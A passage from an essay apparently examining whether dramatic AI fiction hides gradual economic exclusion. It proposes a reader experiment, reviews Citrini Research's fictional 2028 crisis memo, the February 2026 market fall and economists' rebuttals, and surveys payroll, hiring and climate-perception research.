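An experiment could separate the turning point from the villain by using four versions of the insurance story. Maureen would be the protagonist of each, and each would end with ten thousand fewer clerks' jobs:

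| | Somebody plans it | Nobody plans it |
|---|---|---|
| **One Friday** | Haddow dismisses all ten thousand clerks by text message | Every office manager gets the same software update and, without consulting the others, closes the claims desk |
| **Twelve years** | Haddow secretly tells managers to fill only 44 vacancies in every hundred | Each manager leaves some vacancies empty for reasons of their own |

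A fifth group would read a story about something else. The researchers would also need sets of stories about other trades so that the result didn't depend on one plot. Kim used four different shows for the same reason.

The versions should be equally absorbing, or the experiment might only show that people remember the better story. Appel and colleagues achieved this with their two films, which viewers found almost equally engaging. But if gradual stories are usually duller, making them equally gripping removes part of what the critics object to. A second stage could let people choose which story to read, to measure how many pick the one about vacancies.

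It would not be enough to ask participants how worried they were about AI and jobs, because two people can sound like opponents on this subject while expecting much the same future. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about jobs differed mainly over what causes what and over what will happen. Altman and Dalio, for example, agreed that AI will eliminate jobs but disagreed about whether a few people will collect most of the gains and whether the losses will correct themselves without government action. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions about jobs with pessimistic ones, the two conclusions contradicted each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 82% for existential risk.

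The guests also left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Participants in an experiment would probably do the same, so the researchers would have to ask about causes directly. Four measures would cover most of the dispute:

- **Speed:** of a hundred futures in which most office work disappears, how many take less than a year and how many take more than ten?
- **Cause:** how would the participant divide a hundred points of responsibility among executives, competition, customers and governments?
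- **Remedy:** would the participant rather replace the chief executive, tax AI or give employees votes on the company's board?
- **Noticing:** participants see another company's staffing figures one year at a time and say when they think its workers are losing their place.

The test of noticing matters most, because the critics' main complaint is that people used to dramatic stories will miss a slow change. If readers of the Friday story raised the alarm in year nine on average, and readers of the twelve-year story in year five, the result would clearly support the critics. Some of the staffing records should come from companies where nothing is wrong, to check whether either story makes readers see exclusion where there is none.

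The experiment would need about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. Each of the four main groups could have 785, because the researchers would pair the groups one way to compare speeds and another way to compare villains. With the fifth group, the total is a little over 3,900. Even such a small difference could matter, because a popular film reaches millions of people. The researchers should also test everyone again after several months with new staffing records, because people would need to notice gradual exclusion long after seeing a film.

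The fifth group, which read about something else, would show where any difference came from. If readers of the sudden story noticed later than this group, dramatic fiction would be doing harm. If they noticed at the same time, and only readers of the gradual story did better, stories about uprisings would be harmless and the problem would be a shortage of gradual ones. Critics could then commission more of those instead of complaining about *The Terminator*. If all five groups noticed at the same time, critics could still argue that a lifetime of films has an effect that one story doesn't, but they would need the ten-year study of teenagers to show it.

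## A fictional memo about AI and the market fall of February 2026

Participants in experiments like these move a slider or tick a box, while investors who believe a story can sell their shares, and share prices are public. On Sunday 22 February 2026, an investment research firm published a fictional scenario about AI. American share prices fell on Monday, and journalists quickly linked the two events.

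Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The narrator, a financial analyst, looks back over two years to work out how this happened. The piece grew out of a question from its co-author Alap Shah, and its preface describes it as a scenario, not a prediction.

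### How the crisis unfolds

The trouble starts with software. By the middle of 2026, AI writes code so well that companies can threaten to replace the software they rent, and suppliers have to cut their prices. In one scene, a buyer mentions that he has been talking to OpenAI and gets a 30% discount. Suppliers also charge per user, so a customer that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The suppliers then lay off their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

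Other firms with many office workers do the same. Citrini Research puts white-collar workers at half of US employment and about three-quarters of discretionary spending, such as holidays and restaurant meals. When these workers lose their jobs, or fear they will, they spend less. The businesses that lose sales buy more AI to cut costs, which leads to more dismissals.

In the memo, falling sales don't slow this down, because a firm in trouble can keep buying AI to save money. The narrator gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its combined spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. The narrator calls this a "negative feedback loop", but engineers would call it a positive one, because it reinforces itself instead of correcting itself.

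Meanwhile, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) start doing people's shopping. They compare every delivery app, renegotiate subscriptions and find ways around the 2–3% fee on card payments. Companies that made money because their customers were busy or impatient lose that income.

The losses then reach lenders. Investment funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would renew every year. In September 2027 one of those companies, Zendesk, defaults on a $5 billion loan. Some of the money behind such loans turns out to be household savings held by life insurers. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital, which they can't easily raise in a falling market. In November share prices crash.

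By June 2028 the narrator fears a crisis in the $13 trillion mortgage market, but it hasn't happened yet. Borrowers with excellent records no longer have the incomes they borrowed against. Late payments are rising in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle, though they are still well below the levels of 2008.

### What the crash adds to the story

Nobody in the memo sets out to harm anyone. "Each company's individual response was rational," the narrator writes. "The collective result was catastrophic." This is structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a software supplier that refused to cut its staff would only have failed sooner. The characters look for culprits anyway, and protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. Even the narrator, whose story has no villain, decides that "the real villain is time".

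The closest the memo has to a protagonist is the narrator's friend, a senior product manager who earned $180,000 in 2025. She loses her job, searches for six months and then drives for Uber, earning $45,000. She gets only a few sentences, and the narrator says the arithmetic matters more than her story, since a few hundred thousand people like her would push down the pay of existing drivers. That seems a fair way to use a character, because the outcome doesn't depend on any choice she makes, as it does with Maureen Pike.

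The turning points are less convincing, partly because there are several. The narrator calls Mastercard's results of 29 April 2027 "the point of no return", but never explains why the decline could have been reversed before then and not after. The results show revenue up 6% and the value of customers' purchases still growing, though by 3.4% compared with 5.9% the quarter before. Few people outside finance would notice that change. The later turning points are a jump in claims for unemployment benefit and the November crash.

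The memo covers slow change in one sentence. Labour's share of US output fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and in the memo it falls to 46% by 2028. The average decline is 0.16 percentage points a year over the first fifty years and 2.5 points a year over the next four, about sixteen times as fast.

The memo is written for investors, who would have had little reason to worry without the crash. If office workers gradually lost their place in the economy over twenty years while profits grew, shareholders would do well, and an accurate memo might have recommended buying shares. The crash makes investors lose along with the workers. It also sets a deadline, which the ending uses by returning readers to February 2026, when "the canary is still alive".

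In the story, the crash forces people to notice the exclusion. For two or three quarters, dismissed professionals live on their savings and keep up appearances, so the official figures look healthy. This is the memo's best passage on how exclusion could stay hidden, and in a slow decline it might stay hidden for decades. After the crash, politicians start drafting a tax on AI computing and a public claim on its profits. During the insurer's twelve years of unfilled vacancies, politicians never had to act.

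### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 closed down 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Some companies in the memo fell much further. American Express, which the narrator calls the hardest hit of the card companies, fell 7%, and Uber more than 4%, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

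There were other possible causes. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. He announced a new global tariff of 10% and raised it to 15% on Saturday, so traders returned on Monday to both the tariff news and the memo. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* quotes one analyst, Adam Crisafulli, who thought the main reason for the fall was fear about AI, not tariffs. But the fears he described were about AI's effect on software and other industries, and investors had been selling software shares for weeks before the memo.

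The largest falls also match the memo poorly, because it doesn't mention any of the four companies involved. IBM's shares lost 13% after Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help to replace COBOL, an old programming language used on many IBM mainframes. Three software companies, Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, each lost more than 9%, as Jonathan Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*.

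The timing also makes it a little harder to attribute the fall to the memo. Traders had had all of Sunday to read it, but Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a broker's commentary written on the day of the fall, that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before the selling began.

A researcher could compare the companies in the memo with similar companies that it left out. But this might not isolate the memo's effect, because Citrini Research had picked firms that already looked exposed to AI, and investors frightened by other AI news might have sold the same ones. The memo probably pushed down some share prices, including American Express's, but nobody can say how much of the market's 1% fall it explains.

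### The Martian broadcast of 1938

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news on CBS on 30 October 1938. In Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked, packed churches and fled their homes, because the Depression and the approach of war had already put them on edge. He thinks investors in February 2026 were similarly uneasy about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran. Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, likewise said in ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) that few investors had strong convictions and that any doomsday scenario could shake some of them.

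Krugman writes only that the memo may have played a role in the market's fall, but he is less careful about the panic over Welles's 1938 broadcast. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that newspapers had greatly exaggerated it. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only about 2% said they were listening to Welles's programme. Some listeners were frightened, but there is little evidence of mass panic. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate, since radio was taking their advertising and the story made broadcasters look irresponsible.

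For decades, people have cited the broadcast as proof of how strongly fiction can affect an audience, but much of their evidence came from newspaper reports. The account of the panic is a good story, with a brilliant young man, a single night and a crowd in the streets. Bostrom's warning about good stories therefore applies to claims about fiction's power as well as to fiction.

It applies to February 2026 too. Small's article describes the market as "in free fall" on a day when the S&P 500 lost 1%, and a blog post that shook Wall Street makes a better headline than a fall with three or four causes. The two cases differ in that Monday's fall certainly happened, because stock exchanges record prices, but they don't record why anyone sold. Controlled experiments, which find modest effects, are a better guide to the effect a story usually has.

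### The economists' objections

Krugman thinks the memo's economics are wrong. Workers and investors who lose out to AI will spend less, but if AI also makes things cheaper, everybody else can afford more, so he sees no reason for total spending to fall. He couldn't think of a case in which a technology caused a general crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

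Krugman allows an exception if the losers were deeply in debt, because they might then have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He says there is no evidence for this, but the memo describes something close to it, with its mortgages and software loans, so part of the dispute is about how much the losers would owe. He also misreads the memo when he says it doesn't stress the replacement of workers, since dismissals drive its main loop.

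Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied at greater length in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). He first objects to the speed of the change. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and daily use of AI at work was roughly stable. Companies usually adopt a technology slowly, then faster, then slowly again, however quickly the technology improves. Replacing office workers on a large scale would also take far more computing power, which would raise its price and make people the cheaper option again for some tasks. The narrator says there is no natural brake, but these rising prices would act as one.

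The economist Anil Kashyap also doubted the speed. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, he invited anyone who works in a large organisation to consider whether it could change direction that quickly.

Flight's second objection rests on how statisticians define a country's output:

**output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports**

If output rises, something on the right-hand side of the formula must rise too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses. The memo partly escapes this objection, because its economy starts to shrink in early 2027. But in 2028 the narrator still insists that "the output is still there". The memo's best-known phrase is "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. That idea is hard to reconcile with the formula.

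The formula protects people less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented figures, that output is 100 and households consume 70 of it. Output could then rise 5% to 105 while household consumption fell 7% to 65, and the accounts would still balance if the other three items grew from 30 to 40 in total.

Flight accepts a version of this. He writes that if firms could replace nearly all labour at a stable cost, labour's share of income could collapse, but demand wouldn't necessarily fall too, because owners of capital also spend and invest. He expects democratic governments to step in before labour's share collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues would question that, since they expect governments to need their citizens less.

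The economist Tyler Cowen asked where AI companies' revenue would come from if most people couldn't afford to buy things, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *People are getting fake news on their phones*. In Critch and Russell's production web, that revenue comes from other companies.

These objections therefore weaken the case for a crash much more than the idea that people could lose their place in the economy. The slower version even has a historical precedent. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period the Engels' pause, and he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini Research drew a huge audience to the subject by adding a crash, but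 also gave economists an easy reason to dismiss it.

James van Geelen, who founded the firm, gave the scenario a 10–15% chance, according to a summary of Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). His main point was that nobody has tested how the financial system would cope with such a transition. He can fairly cite the low figure to readers who mistook the memo for a forecast, but it doesn't address the objection about demand. The figure may also be too high, since this plot, like Maureen's, depends on a chain of events.

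Bloch answered the memo with more fiction. His *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* retells the scene in which a buyer gets a 30% discount on software, but now the buyer's division spends the savings on hiring three people to enter a new market. Both versions are believable, so neither helps much in deciding which ending is more likely.

*Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the memo isn't frightening enough. In the memo, the best AI agents by 2028 are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. The essay argues that everyone in such a world would probably die, a prediction that investors would have found hard to trade on.

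### The memo's 2026 and the real one

The crash is still in the future, but parts of the story take place in 2026. The actual figures below come from two Xinhua reports, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) and *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and from Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

| | In the memo | In reality |
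|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Near 8,000 by October | 7,404 on 1 December |
| Nasdaq | Above 30,000 by October | 24,800 on 1 December |
| US job openings, October | Below 5.5 million | 7.7 million |
| Interest rate on ten-year US government debt | Starts falling from 4.3% towards 3.2% late in the year | 5.08% on 2 December |
| Wages after inflation | Falling for most of the year | Down about 0.7% over the year to November |

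Share prices are a loose comparison because investors sold AI shares heavily in November. Job openings are a better one, and the real figure was 40% higher than the memo's and the highest since May 2024. The interest rate falls in the memo because bond investors expect people to spend less, but the real rate has risen, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates in December.

Real wages did fall, but that doesn't show the memo's mechanism was at work. Inflation was 3.7%, and attacks on shipping had pushed oil to about $95 a barrel. In July, Anthropic's head of economics saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

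The memo gives no unemployment rate for 2026, but its figure of 1.7 unemployed people for every job opening in October implies a little over nine million unemployed, or about 5.5% of the workforce. The actual rate was 4.1% in October and 4.0% in November. The country lost 6,000 jobs in November, and Rainey explains that the rate fell anyway because people had left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. They may have left for reasons unrelated to AI. Even so, a reader who had learned from the memo to watch for 10.2% would have taken the November figure as good news.

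## How visible economic exclusion is while it happens

Unemployment can stay low while people lose their place in an economy. If people could see this clearly and early from other statistics or their daily experience, they could easily check films about villains and sudden dismissals against the facts, and the films would do little damage. The complaint about fiction is therefore serious only if exclusion is hard to see while it is happening.

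### How a boom can hide a shrinking share

Some invented figures show how this could come about. Output grows 6% a year. Households start with 60% of it as income and lose two percentage points of that share every year, while the rest goes to companies that spend it mostly on more machines. If output starts at 1, households' total income is output multiplied by their share:

| Year | Output | Households' share | Households' total income |
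|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.79 | 40% | 0.72 |
| 13 | 2.13 | 34% | 0.73 |
| 20 | 3.21 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 25 | 4.29 | 10% | 0.43 |

Total household income rises for thirteen years. In year ten, a minister could truthfully say that it had risen by 19%, although households' share of the economy had already fallen by a third. Total household income drops below its starting level only in year 22, and by then households' share is down to 16%.

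Household income keeps rising as long as output grows fast enough to offset households' shrinking share of it. In the first year, their share falls from 60% to 58%, a 3.3% loss that 6% growth easily covers. In year fourteen it falls from 34% to 32%, a 5.9% loss, and growth no longer quite makes up for it. The decline in income then accelerates, although nothing new has happened. Income falls by only 0.2% in year fourteen but by nearly 12% in year 25, so people living through those last few years might well believe a sudden crisis had struck.

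If bargaining power follows the share, people lose it from the first year, although they keep their votes.

It also takes a boom to hide a two-point fall in labor's share of income. Rich countries usually grow at around 2% a year, and at that rate such a fall would cut workers' total income in the first year. Only losses of less than about 1.2 points a year would stay hidden at first. The American decline that Citrini Research's memo cites, 0.16 points a year over half a century, was well below that limit.

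Governments publish estimates of labour's share, and anyone who looked them up would see the share fall in a straight line from the start. But people would have to know which figure to look at, and most judge the economy by their own pay and by whether their friends have jobs.

### Weavers, wages and video shops

In the early nineteenth century, the decline of Britain's handloom weavers showed in their pay before it showed in their numbers. The statistician George Henry Wood estimated that the cotton trade had about 75,000 of them in 1795 and about 240,000 in the 1820s, so a count of jobs would have suggested a thriving occupation. But a weaver's weekly earnings in Bolton fell from about 25 shillings in 1805 to 9 shillings in 1820 and five and a half in 1830. Prices also fell, so the loss in purchasing power was smaller, though still severe. Employment collapsed only afterwards, to about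 123,000 in 1840 and 43,000 in 1850.

By 1820 the handloom weavers' pay had already fallen by more than half, but Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, too few to explain the drop. Pay had fallen because plain weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. An observer who blamed the machines at that point would have been wrong about the cause, but would have foreseen what happened next, when the number of power looms grew to about 100,000 by 1833 and removed any chance of a recovery.

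The weavers knew something was wrong. Besides breaking machines, they campaigned for a legal minimum wage, which Parliament rejected in 1808. In the 1830s a select committee and then a royal commission investigated their distress. This counts against the idea that people can't see slow exclusion happening to them. It also suggests that publicity may not help them much, because Parliament had decades of warning and still gave the weavers no minimum wage.

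Two centuries later, historians still disagree about how British workers as a whole fared during the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Charles Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had concluded in 1983 that manual workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the price and wage data they used.

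If specialists can disagree that much about whether workers gained a little or a lot, a mill hand in 1835 could hardly have known. Contemporaries argued fiercely about poverty, but their arguments lagged behind events. Friedrich Engels published his famous account of English workers' misery in 1845, when, by Allen's figures, wages had begun to catch up with output.

Video rental shops disappeared much faster, and former customers could see it without statistics because they walked past the empty premises. Blockbuster, the largest chain, had about 9,000 shops in 2004. It went bankrupt in 2010, and by early 2014 it had closed the last of the American shops it owned. Even this took about ten years, so speed alone doesn't explain why it was so easy to see. People can tell from the street that a shop has closed, but not that an insurance office has left six posts unfilled.

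### Young workers since 2022

The most detailed recent evidence comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms whose payrolls are run by a company called ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into fifths. They then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT:

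| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | Up about 6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Up about 4% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | Down about 2% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | Down about 11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the other three fifths | Up about 10% |

The paper's main figure comes from the last two rows. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would now be at 110% of its old level. It is actually at 89%, which is 19% lower. The first row does not show this shortfall because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

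The gap also opened in the way that is hardest to see, because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but didn't push more of them out. Young workers' rate of leaving these jobs fell. Base pay barely diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. By contrast, the weavers' pay fell while their numbers grew, so neither pay nor employment is a reliable warning sign by itself.

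Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It was then 15% by their current measure. They had monthly records of millions of people, which no job applicant has. Even so, their summary of the work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), calls the results descriptive and says the data can't establish how much of the gap is due to AI.

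That caution is reasonable because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates. Once the researchers allow for education, the fall in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This may mean that something else has gone wrong for graduates, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people gain at university.

Payroll records show young people's employment in the most exposed fifth falling 13 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The Census Bureau's large annual survey shows a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed its population estimates. Young people may also have found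 jobs at employers outside the payroll sample, in which case some of the apparent exclusion would be moves to other firms.

Researchers at France's central bank and the business school HEC studied more than 1,500 occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), they found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. But Banque de France's *Generative AI*, the bank's own account of the research, reports that firms that use AI heavily don't differ significantly from others in total employment, and fewer contracts are ending as well.

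At a hypothetical firm with a hundred employees, ten people leave and ten join every year. A few years later, only seven leave and seven join each year. The headcount is still a hundred and nobody has lost a job, but three young people a year who would once have started there now have to look elsewhere.

The day after the bank published its findings, a French business site ran an article by Delacroix (2026) headlined *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés* ("AI steals 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates"). The word "steals" supplies a culprit and suggests that the graduates already had the jobs. Journalists evidently face the same difficulty as the screenwriter who invented Haddow, since it is hard to write a strong headline about jobs that were never advertised.

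Canadian data give mixed evidence on whether AI is reducing youth hiring. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study that found "no broad evidence" of AI substantially reducing hiring. Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI might replace. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and one of the study's researchers thinks firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

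The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work, relative to those in less exposed ones. Workers in the two groups continued to lose or leave their jobs at about the same rates. This analysis goes back to 2019, whereas Statistics Canada compared recent hiring with the months before ChatGPT and described much of what it saw as a continuation of older trends. A researcher whose data start partway through a slow decline can easily take it for a background trend. But a decline that began before ChatGPT probably has causes besides ChatGPT.

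Canadian teenagers are in more obvious trouble. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, put unemployment among people aged 15 to 19 at more than 20% by mid-2026. They attribute over 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to people losing or leaving jobs. Few teenagers work as programmers or data-entry clerks, so AI is unlikely to explain most of the rise. A hiring slump can shut young people out of work even when no machine replaces them.

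Evidence from elsewhere in Europe is also mixed. Norwegian workers used generative AI more than those in any other European country in 2025, with 35% using it at work, yet Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers found no evidence that it had made young workers especially vulnerable. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that employment prospects in AI-related fields fell for the young while employment rose for older workers, but it links the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. Findings can also depend on how a study groups ages. Figures from the ECB (2026), the euro area's central bank, show that employment growth turned negative among young workers but picked up among those aged 25 to 29, so a study that combined the two groups might miss both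 changes.

These results support the critics on one point. When researchers find a change, it is mostly in hiring, and it is faint or absent in dismissals and total employment, which get the most attention. But researchers would also find weak and conflicting signs if AI were excluding hardly anyone, so believers in gradual exclusion can't treat every missing effect as proof that the exclusion is well hidden.

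### What people notice

Statisticians at least have tables to study, but most people have to rely on memory and whatever catches their attention. Climate research gives some idea of how well people notice slow changes this way.

Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested two ways of presenting the same warming trend. Some participants saw a graph of a town's winter temperatures over many years, and others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated climate change's effect on the town 0.40 standard deviations higher. Co-written personal stories had about the same advantage over expert vignettes in making a risk feel close.

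Further experiments and a computer model suggested that people took the slow change more seriously because they saw an illusory turning point in it. A run of frozen winters followed by a run of mostly unfrozen ones looks like a sudden shift, even when the underlying temperature has risen steadily. This finding is awkward for critics of dramatic fiction, because the lake record is accurate and nobody picked the data to mislead, yet it apparently works by creating the same impression of suddenness that the critics object to in films.

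The insurer's personnel department could keep a similar record by noting whether each office had hired anyone that year. If departures and new hires were spread randomly, about two of the 200 offices would hire nobody in the first year and about 18 would hire nobody in the twelfth. That is about a ninefold increase, while total hiring falls by roughly half over the same period. A local newspaper could also report this without statistics, since readers would understand a sentence like "nobody under thirty has joined this office since 2031."

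Even a change that people notice can stop seeming remarkable. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2019) compared more than two billion American Twitter posts with local weather records. People posted about temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but they posted less when similar temperatures had occurred in recent years. Their idea of normal weather seemed to come mainly from what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. The posts gave little sign that people had adapted, because extreme temperatures still made their posts more negative in tone.

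If people judged the job market in the same way, an insurance clerk in year twelve would compare hiring with roughly years four to ten, when it was already falling, and so would miss most of the decline. School-leavers would have even less to go on, because they have no earlier job search to compare with. Similarly, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly complained in 1995 that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so failed to notice how much had already been lost.

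Exclusion from work could be either harder or easier to see than a change in the weather. A heatwave affects everyone in a town at once, so neighbours can confirm it, while a hundred rejected applicants may each think they interviewed badly. But parents remember how they got their own first jobs, and a family with an unemployed graduate has a strong reason to ask what has changed.

Recent polls suggest that much of the public is wary of AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll from October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, cites an earlier survey, from 2025, in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. Many people therefore expected job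 losses before researchers could find them in total employment.

It is less clear what they had noticed. Someone might say AI is moving too fast because of a colleague's redundancy, a chatbot that did their homework, the price of electricity or *The Terminator*. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a danger that films have shown them many times. That worry wouldn't help anyone notice that a job had been left unfilled. Pollsters could learn more by asking people whether their employer had replaced the last colleague who left, and how old the replacement was.
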